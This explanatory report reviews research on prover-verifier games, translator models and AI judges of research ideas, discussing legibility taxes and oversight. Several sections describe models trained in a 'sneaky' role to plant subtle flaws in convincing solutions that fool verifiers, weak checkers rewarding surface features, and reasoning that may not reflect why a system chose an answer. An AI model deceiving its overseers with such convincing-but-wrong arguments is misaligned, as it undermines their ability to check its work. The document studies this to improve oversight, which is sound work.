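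The prover has two roles. In the *helpful* role it should be right and convincing, and in the *sneaky* role it should be wrong and convincing. The verifier minimises its average error on an equal mixture of solutions from both. The prover's reward depends on *v* and on whether the solution fits the role, and it has to meet two conditions:

- Any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that does not.
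- Among solutions that fit the role, the one with the higher *v* earns more.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if the prover can produce any possible solution, the stable outcomes of the verifier-first game are exactly the complete and sound ones. (Such an outcome is called a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader chooses knowing that the follower will make its best reply.) If the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would earn more reward by producing it, and the verifier would make an error that a better rule would have avoided. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could earn more reward by switching to any correct solution. If the verifier marked down one of the helpful prover's correct solutions, that would also be an avoidable error.

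The theorem implies no legibility tax, because at the stable point the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Any tax must come from what the theorem leaves out. Real language models can produce only some of the possible solutions, and no training method is guaranteed to find the stable point. The proof also assumes that some verifier can judge every solution perfectly, but a small model may not be able to.

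Kim and Lee object to the definition of completeness. They think it should require only that the verifier accept the prover's solutions when they are correct. A model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs on the others, so building correctness into checkability seems unnatural to them. Under their definition, checkability alone does not force a model to give up any accuracy.

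### One problem through a round

Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard set of grade-school problems and split the training problems equally between the verifier and the prover. Each round trained the verifier first, then the prover. Both models restarted from their initial weights each round, and only the verifier's training solutions changed. In the first round these came from the untrained prover, and in later rounds solutions from earlier rounds' provers replaced some of them.

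In practice the verifier gave each solution a score *V*, which could be any number. For a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, its loss was in effect

loss = −log σ(*V*(correct) − *V*(incorrect)) + λ*V*²,

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the correct solution scores 2 points higher, the first term is about 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the term is about 2.13. The second term, with a small weight λ, stops the scores from drifting away from zero.

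OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a shorter account of the same work, includes a problem in which Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. In the prover's half of the round, a prompt tells a single language model which of the two roles to play. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, in an explanation that is otherwise as coherent as possible.

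For each problem and role, the model writes a batch of solutions, and the verifier scores them. The training program subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution that scores above average earns the difference if it fits the role and loses it if it does not. Every other solution receives −1. The table applies this rule to four solutions. The two mistakes are from OpenAI's examples of sneaky solutions, but the scores are invented.

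| Solution | Answer | Score | Score minus average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy and correct | 45 | 2.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Tidy, but takes 5 × 9 to be 36 | 36 | 1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya | 75 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct, but hard to follow | 45 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the last solution is correct but gets a lower reward than the tidy one with the wrong answer. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule to put convincingness ahead of correctness. The rule departs from their theory, but training went better with it. It is a plausible source of the tax, because it trains the model to abandon correct solutions that the verifier cannot check.

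They also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gave a fixed penalty to every solution that did not fit its role and the verifier's score to the rest. The helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, so the verifier could probably tell them apart without looking for errors. To test this, the team trained a very small model to guess which role had produced a solution. With the main reward, its guesses were almost perfect by the end of the first round but no better than chance in the last. With the alternative reward, the two kinds of solution stayed easy to separate throughout.

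The next round's verifier learns from the sneaky solutions that fooled the previous one, labelled as wrong. The old trick then stops working, and the sneaky prover has to find another. OpenAI's two examples fit this account. The false product, 5 × 9 = 36, comes from round 1. In the round 3 example, every multiplication is right and the mistake is in reading the question. The verifier may have become better at spotting bad arithmetic between those rounds, but two examples are not enough to establish this.

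### What happened to the wrong solutions

The sneaky prover needed more training steps each round to find a convincing wrong solution. Because the helpful and sneaky roles shared weights, Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers that were only ever sneaky. These also took longer to succeed in later rounds. After the initial round, none beat a verifier one-hundredth the size of the prover within 8,000 training steps. A verifier one-thousandth the size of the prover remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4.

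The errors also became smaller. One early high-scoring solution was supposed to work out how many of 120 glasses of lemonade are left after 60% are sold, but it discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculates about the seller's relatives. A solution from round 3, which works out the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet when each gallon covers 400, has only one mistake. It divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the two flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75. The team also had GPT-4 grade short passages of the sneaky solutions. The average grade rose over the rounds, but the worst passage in each solution remained poor.

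A reviewer has to find the one bad step in the second kind of solution, and cannot rely on a general impression of competence because nearly all of the solution is competent.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

To test whether people could follow the solutions, Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid as a whole, not just in its final answer. The contractors could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would have been right half the time. The team paid them for completing the work and did not tell them whether their judgments were right. After dropping four people who did no better than chance, the team had 15,983 judgments.

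The model trained only for correctness did badly on this test. As training continued, its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. The contractors became slower, and OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, which is where a human check would be most useful.

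The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the checkable solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as they had judged the solutions from before training, and the model had become much more accurate. The training had not used human judgments of clarity, and the team was surprised that solutions a small language model could check were also easier for people to check.

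In each round, Kirchner and colleagues left out about a third of the problems, those on which the model's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so the results describe problems of middling difficulty for the model. Contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds, but this finding is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they may have learned or become tired.

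### Eighty per cent against sixty

Kim and Lee put accuracy at about 80% for the model trained only for correctness and 60% for the checkable one. They read these figures from charts by Kirchner and colleagues, who plot the accuracies without stating them. By these figures, the tax is 20 percentage points, and the number of wrong answers doubles.

OpenAI reports that the checkable model improved half as much as the correctness-only model. If the two models ended at 60% and 80%, the starting model must have been at about 40%, which is plausible for a model that had already had some light training on mathematical text. The two accounts are therefore consistent, but this rough check does not confirm either number precisely.

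Kim and Lee also ran a similar game with Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the untrained model got 9.6% right, a model trained only for correctness got 57.0%, and the model trained in the game got 22.3%. The game therefore kept about a quarter of the improvement, compared with half in the original experiment. A tax appeared in both experiments, but its size seems to depend a good deal on the models and the training details. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could follow the solutions.

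The 20-point gap compares the two models before anybody reviews their answers. If a laboratory is going to review them anyway, the comparison changes. Suppose reviewers judge 85% of checkable solutions correctly and 70% of the others, which matches a doubling of errors, and suppose that they are equally good at recognising right and wrong solutions. Out of 100 problems:

- The correctness-only model solves 80. Reviewers accept 56 of these and refuse 24, and they also accept 6 wrong solutions.
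- The checkable model solves 60. Reviewers accept 51 of these and refuse 9, and they also accept 6 wrong solutions.

The gap in usable answers is now 5 instead of 20, because fewer rejections make up for much of the second model's lower accuracy. The review figures are assumptions, but under them checkable solutions do not seem worthwhile, since the laboratory ends up with slightly fewer right answers and the same number of wrong ones. Checkable solutions would be more worthwhile for a model that is often wrong or that is trying to mislead its reviewers.

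Kirchner and colleagues report the contractors' average accuracy, which counts both rejecting correct solutions and accepting incorrect ones as errors, so we can't tell from the experiment how much was lost by rejecting correct solutions.

### Verifiers that were too small or too large

Kirchner and colleagues measured a verifier's size by its computing budget relative to the prover's. Training went much the same way when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's budget, but it failed at both extremes of verifier size.

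A verifier with one ten-thousandth of the prover's budget made training unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. One prover answers the question about Shawna's father with a long preamble about defining "useful concepts" and "naming conventions", then adds up some dollar amounts and concludes that he paid $385. The team suspects that a verifier this limited may be unable to check solutions. If so, it can only reward features that tend to accompany good solutions, and a stronger model can produce those features in a bad solution.

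A verifier as large as the prover had the opposite problem. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Part of the reason may be that a prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself. A strong verifier also probably puts little pressure on the prover to be clear, since it can follow solutions that people can't. The human evidence for this case is weak because it comes from the flawed pilot, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that better training settings might have fixed the problems at both extremes of verifier size.

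If the pattern is real, the choice of checker matters as much as the decision to have one. A laboratory that uses another copy of the same AI system to approve research justifications may get ones that the copy accepts but the staff can't understand. People reviewing a far more capable system might be closer to the smallest verifier, and they can avoid the same outcome only if they can really check the argument.

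### Why the tax may be overstated

The tax may look larger than it has to be because, as Kirchner and colleagues point out, the model's working and its proof were the same text. The model had to write a clean proof straight away, without the rough working a person would do first, and training penalised any working that the verifier could not follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using a second model to turn the first one's working into a readable proof, which Kim and Lee later tried. Kim and Lee also suspect that the lack of private working before the proof may have been another main cause of the tax.

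The sneaky role may have added to the loss of accuracy. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest this may be because it shares its weights with a prover trained to be wrong. If so, this part of the loss is specific to this game, and a laboratory could avoid it by training two separate models.

The measured tax also depends on when the baseline's training stopped. The correctness-only model became less legible as it trained, so stopping earlier would have given a less accurate but more legible baseline. The team knew of no principled way to decide when to stop.

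All of this suggests that the tax on arithmetic could be smaller than 20 points. But the experiment was an easy case for legibility. It used one set of simple, fairly standard problems, and the starting model had already trained on human-written mathematics, including some problems from the same collection. People also habitually justify mathematical answers in writing, and Kirchner and colleagues note that not every judgment can be justified this way.

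### A proposal without an answer key

The verifier in this game judges solutions without seeing the answers. Training requires the answers, because a program uses them to grade every solution the prover writes, and the verifier learns from those grades which solutions to distrust. This takes almost no work in maths, because one known answer can be used to grade any number of new solutions to the same problem. A record of past research can be used to grade only the research in it. If a model proposes a new experiment, somebody has to run it or predict its result before the proposal can be labelled.

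Part of the game could still work for research. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to apply wherever the set of possible answers is finite, as it is in a choice between two existing ideas. With Tong and colleagues' pairs of papers, for example, a helpful prover could argue for the paper that later received more citations and a sneaky prover for the other. The verifier would learn which kinds of argument tend to accompany the better choice. It is uncertain whether that skill would carry over to proposals with no citation record, since Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single dataset and did not test transfer to other subjects.

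The theorem's guarantee does not apply to research proposals, because it requires a verifier that can judge every solution correctly. A reviewer could spend a month checking every fact in a proposal and still not know how the experiment will turn out.

Strict soundness would also be a bad rule for a funding panel. It requires the reviewer to refuse every proposal that will fail, and when nobody can know which those are, the only safe policy is to refuse them all. A workable standard would be closer to calibration, meaning that about three in ten of the proposals that a reviewer gives a 30% chance of success do succeed. Some good directions will then look weak on paper even to an excellent reviewer, and better writing cannot prevent the loss from refusing them.

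It is also unclear how much of research judgment a system can write down. Language models do sums more accurately when they work in steps, so in arithmetic a readable argument and a correct answer largely go together. If judging research is more like recognising a face, which is hard to put into words, training a system to give checkable arguments would push it towards the directions it can argue for. Separating the working from the proof would not help with the other directions, because there would be no written working to translate.

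## Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their model's legibility tax was larger because it had to work out the answer and present it in a single text. Kim and Lee, at KAIST in South Korea, separated the two jobs. They trained a *solver* for correctness alone and then froze it. A second model, the *translator*, learned to rewrite the solver's output as a proof that a small verifier could check. As long as the translator keeps the solver's answer, making the proof clearer cannot reduce the system's accuracy.

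### Two translators and a verifier

The prompt assigns the translator one of two roles. The *faithful translator* receives the problem and the solver's solution and writes a clear proof of the solver's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The *sneaky translator* writes an equally clear proof of a wrong answer. It also receives the correct answer, so that it can be sure to avoid that answer without solving the problem itself. The verifier sees only the problem and one proof, and estimates the probability that the proof's answer is correct.

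Kim and Lee used 16,000 grade-school maths problems, half to train the verifier and half to train the solver and translator. The solver wrote 16 solutions to each problem. In each of eight rounds, they trained the translator against the current verifier, then trained a new verifier on proofs from every translator so far, giving recent proofs more weight. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing false proofs in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool.

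Their theorem again assumes that the verifier commits to its strategy first. It proves that the outcome is stable exactly when three conditions hold:

- The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier fully accepts every proof by the faithful translator that has the correct answer (completeness).
- The verifier gives a score of zero to every proof with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it (soundness).

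Completeness and soundness follow much as in the original game. The faithful translator keeps the solver's answer because it gets a higher reward for any proof that keeps that answer than for any proof that does not.

These conditions don't require the solver to be accurate, so the theorem holds whether it gets 95% of problems right or 5%. The verifier rejects the proofs of wrong answers. Under these ideal conditions, it would not reject any of a laboratory's correct answers. Real models may not meet the conditions, for the same reasons as in the original game.

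### Arguing for a wrong answer

In the theorem, the faithful translator earns more for a more convincing proof even when the solver is wrong. A translator trained that way would learn to make the solver's mistakes persuasive. Kim and Lee therefore used a different reward in practice. The translator writes four proofs of each solution, and the training program rescales the verifier's scores for the four so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. A proof gets −2 if it does not fit its role, or if its rescaled score *v′* is zero or less. A sneaky proof with a positive score earns *v′*. A faithful proof with a positive score earns

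reward = (2*c* − 1)*v′*,

where *c* is 1 if the solver's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The faithful translator therefore gains from being convincing when the solver is right and loses from it when the solver is wrong. The table applies the rule to four proofs that all fit their role, with invented scores.

| Rescaled verifier score | Faithful, solver right | Faithful, solver wrong | Sneaky |
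|---|---|---|---|
| +1.4 | +1.4 | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| −0.2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The published formula does not quite work as it seems intended to. When the solver is wrong, the translator is penalized more for a very convincing proof than for one just above average, but most for the two least convincing proofs. With four proofs, a rescaled score cannot exceed about 1.7, so scoring below average is always worst. The translator does best with a proof slightly more convincing than its others, so the formula gives it little incentive to make a weak case look weak. The code may differ from the printed formula.

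The translator also cannot look up whether the solver is right. It can only learn to write less convincingly when the solver's working looks wrong.

### What the translator kept

The trained solver got 57.0% of the 1,024 test problems right, and 56.9% after translation, a difference of one problem. The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The untrained model got 9.6% of the problems right, and the model trained to solve and explain in a single text got 22.3%.

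The faithful translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the 99.8% mainly measures how reliably the translator copies a number. It does not measure whether the translator kept the reasoning.

One of Kim and Lee's own examples is a reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver has to find the total. It calculates 3 × 42 = 126, then adds 42 to get 168. Before training, the faithful translator included both steps in a wordy proof. By the eighth round, its proof was much shorter and gave yesterday's 42 and today's 126, then stated the answer as 168 without adding them. The sneaky translator's proof from the same round also gives 42 and 126, but states the answer as 126. The two proofs differ only in the final number, and a reader has to do the missing addition to know which is right. This is a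 single example, but it shows that a proof can become shorter and tidier while losing its most important step.

Kim and Lee did not test the proofs on human readers, so they base their claim of better legibility on the samples and on the proofs becoming shorter and more structured. The models were small and old (Llama-2-7b-chat dates from 2023), and the problems were easy by current standards.

The comparison with joint training also favours the translator. The solver could write up to 2,048 tokens of working before a proof was required, whereas the jointly trained model had to start on its proof immediately. Kim and Lee suggest letting the joint model think first. They also ended joint training at the fourth round because its sneaky prover could not catch up with the helpful one. The result is good evidence that a separate translator can avoid the loss of accuracy, but not that it is the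 only way.

### Right answers that the verifier refuses

A laboratory that requires explanations can use a correct answer only if the verifier accepts its proof. Kim and Lee report the accuracy of the translated answers and the verifier's average scores during training, but not how many correct proofs the verifier accepted. Their 56.9% accuracy includes any correct answers that the verifier would have rejected, so the experiment measures the loss in accuracy but not the further loss from rejecting correct answers.

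In this experiment, the verifier would have to reject most of the translated system's correct proofs to change the conclusion. Even if the verifier accepted every correct proof from the jointly trained model, the translated system would provide more usable answers as long as more than 39% of its own correct proofs were accepted. With the 80% and 60% accuracies that Kim and Lee attribute to the original experiment, this threshold would be 75%.

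For research directions, the rejection cost could grow when the accuracy cost disappears. In the earlier example of a laboratory that funds ten projects, readable picks were worth 9, reviewers replaced three of them with ideas worth 5, and the total tax was 2.2. A translator would bring the average pick back to 10. If reviewers still accept seven, each refusal loses 5 instead of 4, so the rejection cost rises from 1.2 to 1.5. The total tax still falls, from 2.2 to 1.5.

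But reviewers may accept fewer than seven of the ten, because a system that doesn't have to give reasons will probably choose more directions that are hard to argue for. If they accept only five, the loss from rejections is 2.5, and the laboratory would have done better with a system whose reasoning was readable all along. The break-even acceptance rate in this example is 56%.

### Harder problems and stronger checkers

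Checkers differ widely in how often they reject good work. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), language models monitored written reasoning step by step without seeing its conclusion. DeepSeek V4 Flash raised at least one objection to about 82% of the error-free samples, while Fable 5 did so for about 3%. A laboratory that relied on DeepSeek V4 Flash as its checker would get almost no value from a good translation.

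Clearer reasoning may reduce false alarms, at least in mathematics. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the opening parts of solutions by 12 open reasoning models and measured how often the small models finished the problem correctly. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its reasoning ranked 11th for usefulness to the small models. Accuracy and usefulness did not always conflict, since Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness.

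Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge whether solutions were correct. On maths problems with planted errors, the more useful a reasoning model's solutions were to small models, the more often a checker was right when it flagged a solution as wrong (a rank correlation of 0.90 for one checker). On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once they controlled for the length of the reasoning. They suggest that checking such answers takes factual knowledge that the small models lacked and could not work out from the text. The study is correlational and had no human readers, but the explanation is plausible. It matters for research proposals because a clear translation does not give reviewers the background knowledge they need to judge whether the reasons are good.

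Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested translation on much harder mathematics, without a sneaky translator or any training. A language model rewrites a proof as a set of short modules, each stating its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model then checks each module separately, and a final step combines the objections into a verdict.

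On 200 AI-written proofs for olympiad and Putnam competition problems, translation found about as many of the faulty steps as a model that read the original proofs, and it wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. That is encouraging for reducing wrong rejections. When judging whole proofs, translation caught many more of the flawed ones, but its rejections were not consistently more likely to be correct. Barkallah and colleagues say that producing a faithful translation is not trivial, and in some tests they had a model compare the translation with the original and repair any differences.

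*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how human experts judge research-level proofs. Thirty mathematicians graded 39 proofs by four AI systems, on ten problems that other mathematicians had solved but not published. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed. The referees often complained that the proofs covered routine steps in great detail and skimmed over the hardest ones, as the library proof did. The organisers told referees not to grade a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however badly written it was. That rule was sensible for a test of correctness, but it means the results cannot show how many correct proofs a panel would reject for poor explanation.

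Barkallah and colleagues ran their checker on 16 of these proofs. With translation, a single pass found 66% of the errors the referees had identified, compared with 54% without it. The share of objections that were justified was almost the same (77% and 76%). Only three of the 16 proofs were correct, too few to estimate how often the checker rejects correct ones.

*Explorable Proofs* (2026) reports a study with 16 participants in which those who used interactive versions of written proofs answered comprehension questions more correctly and in more detail than those who used a chatbot. The tool was designed for undergraduates in introductory courses, and no participant had to accept or reject a proof.

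Outside organised tests, many correct results may go unread. According to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), many AI-generated solutions to open problems are likely to be correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for them. Some submitters have said they are not qualified to do so themselves.

### Translating the choice of a direction

In some research, people already explain what AI systems discover. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted work in information theory, describes researchers turning AI discoveries into proofs and explaining the constructions, which can expose gaps. But in every case surveyed, people had formulated or selected the research question, so they were explaining a solution they could check, not an AI's reasons for thinking a question was worth asking.

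A justification for a research direction gives weaker support than a proof, which can be sound however the solver found the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that visible reasoning can be incomplete or made up afterwards, so the claims in a justification may all be true and still have nothing to do with why the system chose the direction. Reviewers who check those claims would then learn little about whether the system's judgment was good.

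Training a translator requires known answers, as the original game does. Kim and Lee use them to reward the solver, label proofs for the verifier, tell the sneaky translator what to avoid, and decide whether the faithful translator should be convincing. If the answers came from Tong and colleagues' pairs of papers, the faithful translator would argue for the solver's pick, and the sneaky translator would argue for the paper with fewer citations.

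Whenever the solver picked the wrong paper, both translators would argue for the same one. If a paper succeeded for reasons that nobody could see in its title and abstract or put into words, the honest case for it would look much like the sneaky case for a paper that failed. A well-trained verifier would give both a middling score, so a laboratory that could fund only one idea in a hundred would fund neither.

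## Judging research pitches with and without written reasoning

Kim and Lee's solver wrote out its working before answering, as models doing arithmetic generally should. A system that judges research ideas might do better without written working, which would leave a translator with nothing to translate. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this possibility at Tsinghua University in Beijing in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*. They trained some models to give only a verdict on a social-science idea and others to write an argument before giving a verdict. They used the standing of the journal in which each paper appeared as the training outcome. Unlike Tong and colleagues, they also compared the models with people, asking journal editors to judge the same ideas.

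### From article to pitch

The main test uses 120 management research articles that appeared after June 2025. A language model, Qwen3-235B, condensed each one into a *pitch* of 120 to 150 words, which sets out the problem, the gap in earlier research, the question, the approach and the claimed contribution. The model's instructions were to leave out the results, the journal and the authors' names, and not to improve on the original, so that a weakly argued idea would still look weak.

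One pitch is about job applicants who list video gaming on their CVs. According to the pitch, gaming may build useful skills but recruiters may think gamers lazy, and nobody has tested how such CVs fare. The proposed experiment compares gaming with volleyball. The last sentence of the pitch mentions a "disconnect between potential skill benefits and actual hiring biases", which more or less gives away the result. The pitches therefore differ somewhat from what a researcher could have written before doing the study.

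Management specialists on the team sorted 19 journals into four tiers named exceptional, strong, fair and limited. Each pitch takes the tier of the journal that published its article. The test has 30 pitches from each tier, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

### One word of training signal

The team turned four models into direct judges: GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, and two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B. The training data were 4,479 other pitches from articles of 2020 to 2025, each with an instruction to reply with the name of a tier and nothing else. For each pitch, training reduced

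loss = −log *p*(correct tier).

A model that gives the correct tier a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives it 0.60 has a loss of 0.51. Training used only the correct label, not the reasons a pitch belonged in its tier. At test time, a program took the most probable of the four labels as the model's verdict. Training all four models cost less than $300.

| Judge | Accuracy on the management pitches |
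|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading general models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual editors, average | 36.2% |
| Reasoning judge | 40.3% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Direct judges | 55.0% to 59.2% |

The majority votes exclude pitches with tied votes. The 48 editors and editorial board members each rated about eight pitches, so every pitch had about three expert ratings.

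This is the first result so far in which outcome training beats people at judging research ideas, and it supports the first premise of the case against explanation requirements. But the margin probably overstates the difference in judgment. The direct judges were trained on thousands of examples of what these journals publish. The editors had seen none in this form, and they answered a question about the idea's quality. The median editor spent about 15 minutes on the whole task, or roughly two minutes per pitch. The editors hardly agreed on which tier a pitch belonged to (0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they agreed moderately on the order of the pitches (0.307 on a similar scale).

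Gong and colleagues also ran a test without tiers, in which they showed models 300 pairs of pitches and asked which was stronger. The trained GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the untrained version and 78.7% for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Training had raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by more on the four-tier task, from 32.5% to 55.0%, so a good part of that gain seems to come from learning how to use the scale. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had put 87% of the pitches in the strong tier. No editors took part in the test on pairs.

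The editors also did better at the top of the scale than their overall accuracy suggests. When their majority vote was "exceptional", it was right 63% of the time. Gong and colleagues averaged the probabilities of two direct judges, GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen3-30B, and this pair labelled 38 pitches exceptional and was right about 23 of them (61%). But the pair found 77% of the exceptional pitches, while the editors found 23%. If a laboratory can fund only one idea, a reviewer who recognises few good ideas but is usually right about them may serve it almost as well as one who recognises most of them.

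### The judge that argued first

The team trained the reasoning judge by reinforcement learning. The judge wrote an argument and then named a tier, earning a reward of 1 for the correct tier, 0.3 for an adjacent tier and 0 for anything further off. The reward was also 0 if the argument supported a different tier from the one named, even when the named tier was correct.

The result of 40.3% is 15 to 19 points below those of the direct judges. If requiring reasons caused the whole gap, the loss of accuracy would be about as large as the one in the grade-school maths experiment. Gong and colleagues think it caused most of the gap. In their view, research judgment is *tacit* (people have it but cannot state it), and a model that has to spell out its reasons can abandon a sound initial judgment. They cite psychological research that found something similar in people.

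Their most direct evidence comes from cases where the argument and the verdict disagreed. The reasoning judge's accuracy "dropped markedly" in those cases, but came close to the direct judges' level when the argument and the verdict agreed. They do not give figures for either result or report how often the two disagreed.

Differences in difficulty between pitches could also explain the pattern. An argument and a verdict are more likely to agree on an easy pitch than on a hard one, so accuracy would be higher where they agree even if writing had no effect on judgment. The same selection effect appears among the direct judges, who were right on 71% of the 51 pitches where all four gave the same verdict, well above the accuracy of any one of them. To show that writing an argument made the judgments worse, the team would have to compare both kinds of judge on the same pitches.

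The study's supplement shows how much else differed between the two.

| | Direct judges | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano, and the ordinary versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-32B |
| What training raises | Probability of the correct tier | Reward for texts the model happens to write |
| Credit for an adjacent tier | None | 0.3 |
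| Help during training | None | Hints based on the correct tier |
| Reading the verdict | Highest of four probabilities | Tier named in each of eight sampled texts |

The credit for adjacent tiers matters because the test gives none. Suppose a judge estimates that a pitch has a 40% chance of being exceptional, 35% of being strong, 20% of being fair and 5% of being limited. "Exceptional" is the verdict most likely to be correct, but it earns an average reward of 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.505, while "strong" earns 0.35 + 0.3 × (0.40 + 0.20) = 0.53. The reward therefore trains the judge to say "strong" here, and to favor the middle tiers whenever it is unsure. The direct judges' training did not push them toward the middle tiers.

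The hints may have hurt as well. During training, the model made eight trial attempts at each pitch. If fewer than two were correct, the program wrote a hint from the failed attempts and the correct tier, and added it to the prompt. There were no hints at test time. A model trained this way may learn to argue for a tier that the prompt already suggests, which is a different skill from finding the tier.

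Any of these differences could have lowered the reasoning judge's score for reasons unrelated to legibility. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one starting model with the same method and reward, and let only one of them write before its verdict. Without that experiment, we know only that the two training recipes differ by 15 to 19 points, and writing reasons could account for anywhere from none to most of that gap.

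### The same model with reasoning on and off

In a second comparison, in May 2026, Gong and colleagues ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with and without reasoning on 1,520 pitches from management and seven other social sciences. The model had not been trained on journal outcomes. It was right 32.3% of the time with reasoning switched off and 31.2% of the time with extended reasoning.

The difference is barely distinguishable from zero (the 95% interval runs from −2.3 points to 0.0), and about half of it comes from management, which supplied only 120 pitches. Accuracy in that field fell from 34.2% to 27.1%, while the average fall across the other seven fields was under 0.7 points. The scoring methods also differed. The team calculated the first figure from probabilities and the second from eight sampled answers per pitch. The safest reading is that extended reasoning did not help.

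The comparison also provides little evidence about trained judges. GPT-5.5 was close to guessing both with and without written reasoning, so the reasoning could hardly have made its judgments worse.

Other studies give more favorable evidence on written reasoning. Tong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train their citation judge to reason before its verdict, and it became much more accurate. It had far more training examples than the 4,479 pitches here, and a simpler question with two possible answers. This result suggests the method can work with enough data. On *TASTE*, a benchmark that tests models' judgment of AI safety research proposals, Fable 5 improved with more computation for reasoning, but the other models did not. The benchmark's correct answers came from pairs of researchers who discussed each comparison and each spent less than an hour on it, so it measures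 agreement with considered expert opinion. Explicit reasoning may suit that target better than it suits journal tiers.

### Acting only on the confident verdicts

A direct judge gives no reasons, so Gong and colleagues use the probability of its top label as its confidence. They ranked pitches by this confidence for three direct judges in each of eight fields. Among the most confident tenth of verdicts, accuracy averaged 94.6%. It ranged from 75% for one judge in political science to 100% in about half of the 24 combinations of judge and field, but the figure for each combination is based on only 12 or 20 pitches.

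Such a signal is unusual. GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off was severely overconfident, with an average gap of 63 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. The editors' confidence in a rating was almost unrelated to whether the rating was correct, so asking panel members how sure they are would be of little use.

The team proposes *triage*, in which an institution acts directly on the judge's confident verdicts and sends the rest to human reviewers. A laboratory that requires explanations could use triage to waive that rule where the judge's record is strongest. It would rely on the record instead of reasons, as chess players do when they trust an engine.

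Exceptional ideas are much rarer in a real pool than in the test, where they made up a quarter of the pitches. The averaged pair of judges wrongly labelled 15 of the 90 other pitches exceptional. If one idea in a hundred were exceptional and the other 99 were like those 90, the pair would label about 17 ideas exceptional, with a 77% chance that the exceptional one was among them. That would be a useful first cut, but someone would still have to choose among the 17. Keeping only the most confident verdicts would shorten the list but might also drop the exceptional idea.

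The second difficulty is that triage would probably waive the explanation requirement for familiar-looking ideas and keep it for strange ones, where refusals are likely to do the most harm. The judge's confidence presumably depends on how closely a pitch resembles ones it has seen do well or badly. An idea unlike anything in the journals would probably get a middling score and go to the reviewers, who would ask for reasons. Gong and colleagues did not test this, since they did not measure how unusual the pitches were.

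### What a journal's rank measures

A judge that rates a pitch "exceptional" is predicting the tier of journal that will publish the idea, not whether the idea will turn out well. It can make that prediction without assessing the idea. For instance, The Leadership Quarterly is in the fair tier, so a judge that tended to rate pitches about leadership as fair would do better than guessing, even if it considered only the topic.

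Gong and colleagues found this shortcut in the general models. When a prompt named the journals in each tier, the models' written reasoning listed journals and matched the pitch to a likely one by topic and style, so the team left that prompt out of the main comparison. The direct judges could have learned the same shortcut, because their training labels come from the same journals, but their one-word output would not show it. Although written reasoning did not improve accuracy here, it let the team see the general models using the shortcut.

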